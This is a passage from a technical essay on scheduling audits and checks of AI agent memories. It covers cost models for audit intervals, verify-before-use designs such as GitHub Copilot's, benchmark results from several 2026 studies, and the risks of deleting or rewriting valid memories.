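Let an audit cost 10, let each error cost 1 per day, and let two new errors arise each day. Without copying, the best interval is √10, or about 3.2 days. If each error also produces a copy every two days on average (g = 0.5), the best interval falls to about 2.2 days. That figure uses the full exponential, for which the best T satisfies

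(gT − 1)e^(gT) + 1 = cg²/(wr)

The two-term approximation gives 2.4 days. The table also uses the full exponential.

| Audit interval | Cost per day without copying | Cost per day with copying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| 2.2 days | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| 3.2 days | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| 7 days | 8.4 | 34.1 |
| 14 days | 14.7 | 623 |

Copying changes the best interval only moderately, but it makes long intervals much more expensive. Weekly audits cost a third more than the minimum without copying and more than four times the minimum with it. A team that doesn't know how fast its errors spread should therefore err toward a shorter interval. The figure for 14 days is unrealistic because copying would slow as agents ran out of places to repeat the error.

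Audits that miss errors cause a further problem. If each audit finds a random fraction C of the errors, the rest multiply by e^(gT) before the next one. The number of errors stays under control only if (1 − C)e^(gT) is less than 1, which means

T < ln(1/(1 − C))/g

With g = 0.5, an audit that finds 80% of errors must run at least every 3.2 days to stop the errors from growing without limit, and one that finds half must run at least every 1.4 days. The best of Liu and Zhao's three models rejected 41% of unsupported memories, and an audit with that coverage would have to run about once a day. Deleting an error's copies along with the original raises C, which allows a longer interval between audits.

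A software team could estimate g from its version history. This preserves every earlier state of the code, so the team can count how often a known bad pattern appeared on successive dates. The estimate should come from a period without clean-ups, since these would hide some of the growth.

### Checking a memory just before using it

An agent can also check each memory just before using it. GitHub (2026) explains in *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* why it chose this method for its coding assistant. A separate service to clean up stored memories would have been complex and expensive, and agents would still have had to resolve conflicts when reading the memories. Copilot instead stores each memory with references to the lines of code that support it. An agent reads those lines before using the memory and is encouraged to save a corrected version if they contradict it.

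GitHub tested this by planting false memories whose references pointed to irrelevant or missing code, and reports that the agents consistently found the contradictions. In a separate trial, developers merged 90% of the agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not. The trial did not separate the effect of checking memories from the effect of having them.

Checking before use saves the most work on entries that agents seldom need. An entry used once a month needs one check a month, compared with about 14 if an audit covers it every 2.2 days. The check also leaves little time for the entry to go out of date before the agent acts on it. A reliable check prevents errors from being copied, because the agent never acts on the false entry.

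Like demand scrubbing in computer memory, this method leaves errors in entries that nobody reads. Unread errors matter less in notes than in data that a computer may later need to recover, but they can still crowd better entries out of search results. The agent also can't check a useful memory that its search fails to find.

Code is harder to check before use. An agent can pick up a bad pattern from any file it reads, so there may be no single moment of use. Periodic scans are therefore better suited to patterns in code, and checks before use to factual notes that have a clear source.

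### Setting the check by what is at stake

Checking every memory before every action can waste effort. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shipping address that an agent stored 60 days ago. The agent might reasonably send routine documents there without checking, but it should confirm the address before sending something valuable.

Their model makes this precise. Let p be the probability that the memory is wrong, θ the loss from acting on a wrong memory, κ the cost of declining to act, and c the cost of a check. Acting at once costs pθ on average. If the check is always right, checking first costs c + pκ, because the agent declines only when the memory proves wrong. Checking is therefore better than acting at once when

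θ > κ + c/p

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the address is wrong, asking the customer costs $1 and not shipping costs $10. The agent should then ask if a lost parcel would cost more than $30. If the customer might confirm a wrong address, some losses are so large that the agent should not ship even after a confirmation, so there is no point in asking.

Wang and colleagues built this reasoning into a program that reviews an agent's proposed actions. They compared it with a static policy, which received the same information but did not adapt its choice of checks to earlier results. On ToolSandbox, a benchmark of simulated software tools, the program reduced verification cost by 33.9%. Neither let a harmful action through in the cases the program could evaluate, and task success was 73.9% with the program and 72.3% with the static policy.

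On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, verification cost fell by 21.3%, but task success also fell, from 30.5% to 28.0%. The table compares these results with always or never checking.

| Policy on AppWorld | Verification cost | Task success | Harmful actions let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0 | 35.5% | 19.0% |
| Always check | 5.60 | 11.0% | 6.3% |
| Static policy | 2.66 | 30.5% | 8.4% |
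| Program of Wang and colleagues | 2.09 | 28.0% | 7.9% |

The small differences between the last two rows are uncertain because the test had only 100 tasks. The harm from checking everything is much clearer, since it reduced task success by more than two thirds compared with never checking.

A separate test varied the size of the possible loss while keeping the action and the memory the same. The program checked none of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases. A periodic audit cannot distinguish cases by possible loss, because it examines an entry before anyone knows what action will depend on it.

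### Measurements of different recheck schedules

In *ERRAND*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) come closer to measuring the effect of timing. They gave a small language model 26 notes about a simulated world of tools. Every note was true at the start, but paths, settings and prices changed without warning over 2,000 steps. When the notes were not maintained, the model succeeded on 85.8% of the steps that relied on a note that was still true, and on 6.3% of those that relied on an outdated one.

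Wu and colleagues compared several ways of choosing rechecks, with a cap on how many the agent could make. Each recheck took a step that the agent could have spent on its task. Under eager rechecking, the agent acts on doubts without weighing the value of each check. The table shows the share of relevant steps that succeeded.

| Method | Up to 6 rechecks per 100 steps | Up to 12 | Up to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
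| No rechecks | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Fixed schedule | 58.1% | 61.4% | 64.9% |
| Random rechecks | 55.1% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Eager rechecks | 57.8% | 61.9% | 66.2% |
| ERRAND | 65.8% | 71.9% | 71.5% |

ERRAND, the method that Wu and colleagues propose, estimates the probability q that each note is out of date. If using a false note causes a loss of ℓ and withholding a true one causes a loss of g, the value of a recheck is the smaller of qℓ and (1 − q)g, weighted by how often the agent uses the note. A recheck is worth little if the note is almost certainly true or almost certainly false, because the result would rarely change what the agent does. The agent's work also sometimes shows whether a note still holds, without a recheck.

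With a cap of 6 rechecks per 100 steps, ERRAND did slightly better than the fixed schedule with a cap of 24. Choosing which notes to check therefore mattered more than quadrupling the cap. Without a cap, ERRAND used 11.0% of steps for rechecks. Eager rechecking used 70.7% and had a lower success rate than ERRAND with a cap.

Calendar-based schedules can work well if the planner knows how fast facts change. In a second simulated world, a schedule based on published estimates reached 68.3% success when the estimates were roughly right, but only 46.7% when facts changed at very different rates. ERRAND stayed between 66.5% and 69.7%. But ERRAND depends on good estimates of q. When they were poorly calibrated, its success rate in the first world fell from 71.3% to 58.3%.

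Wu and colleagues also tested a filter that had perfect information about which notes were out of date and hid those notes from the agent. It scored only 53.8%, because hiding a false note does not supply the true fact. An audit that only deletes entries would have the same limitation.

Wu and colleagues tested only notes that were true when the agent received them, not notes that the agent wrote for itself, which may be false from the start. They also didn't measure how quickly errors spread by copying, so their results can't be used to estimate g in the model above.

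### Audits that damage good entries

An audit can damage an agent's memory, just as a test can wear out a generator. If a harness used Liu and Zhao's three models to decide what to delete, between 37% and 62% of the deleted memories would be valid. The share is this high, even though the models reject only a small fraction of valid memories, because valid memories outnumber unsupported ones four to one.

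Losing a valid memory can be as harmful as keeping a false one. In Liu and Zhao's tests, replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points. Removing the correct memory raised the failure rate by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that depended on that memory.

Stricter checks can make models reject more valid memories. Liu and Zhao asked the models to confirm four additional details of each valid memory, all of them true. Google's Gemma then accepted 2.6% of these memories, down from 93.3%, and Meta's Llama accepted 35.5%, down from 97.4%. The share barely changed for Alibaba's Qwen. An operator should therefore test a stricter audit on entries known to be true before letting it delete anything.

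Wrongful deletions lengthen the best interval between audits. Suppose each audit in the copying model also deletes two true entries, and each loss costs 5. The effective cost of an audit rises from 10 to 20, and the best interval rises from 2.2 to 2.8 days. The next audit can't detect a deleted entry, as it could a valve left shut after a test, so the loss may be permanent unless the harness keeps a copy.

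Rewriting memories carries a similar risk. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve without any memory. They gave the model the correct solutions and had it update a set of general lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only 52.6% of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds.

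Since the solutions were correct, the damage must have come from the rewriting. Zhang and colleagues found that the model grouped unrelated puzzles together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. Liu and Zhao found that stored facts drifted in a similar way. When Gemma wrote the memories, the share with altered timing rose from 8.4% when first written to 69.7% after four rounds of rewriting, though other factors also changed between rounds.

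Newer models had the same problem when they managed their own memory. Zhang and colleagues gave four of them full control over what to keep, revise or delete for 400 steps. Each model's accuracy rose at first, then fell 10 to 22 points from its peak. Only Claude Sonnet 5 finished above the score it got without memory. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original records and rewriting them into general lessons only when there is a good reason, not after every task.

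### Scheduled clean-up in current products

Some products now include periodic clean-up. In May 2026, Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews an agent's past sessions and reorganises its memory. Developers can let it update the memory automatically or review the changes first.

According to *Dreams*, Anthropic's documentation for the product, each run reads an existing memory store and 1 to 100 past sessions. It merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries and writes the result to a new store. The old store stays unchanged, so a developer can go back to it if the clean-up removed something useful. A run typically takes from minutes to a few hours.

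The documentation leaves the interval between dreaming runs to the developer. The price rises roughly in proportion to the number and length of the sessions, so one run for every ten sessions should cost about as much in total as one for every hundred, and price is not a strong reason to run it less often. A better reason, suggested by the results of Zhang and colleagues, is that each additional round of rewriting may lose information. Dreaming works partly from the original sessions, which may reduce that loss, but a developer would have to compare different intervals to find out.

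Researchers are also designing clean-ups that are easier to undo. *MEMOIR* (2026) describes a memory system with periodic "sleep" phases, in which a language model decides whether to merge entries or retire old ones. If the model's answer is unclear, the system leaves the entries unchanged. It can also restore any entry it retired as out of date. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) recommends making both retention and deletion reversible where possible.

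Copilot checks entries before use and also applies a fixed time limit. According to GitHub's documentation, the system deletes any entry that goes unused for 28 days, and a successful check and use may restart the 28 days. The limit removes old entries without anyone having to judge whether they are true, but it also removes true entries that agents seldom need. If an agent uses an entry at random times, averaging once a week, and each use restarts the 28 days, the chance that the entry is deleted before its next use is about 2%. For an entry used once every two months on average, the chance is about 63%.
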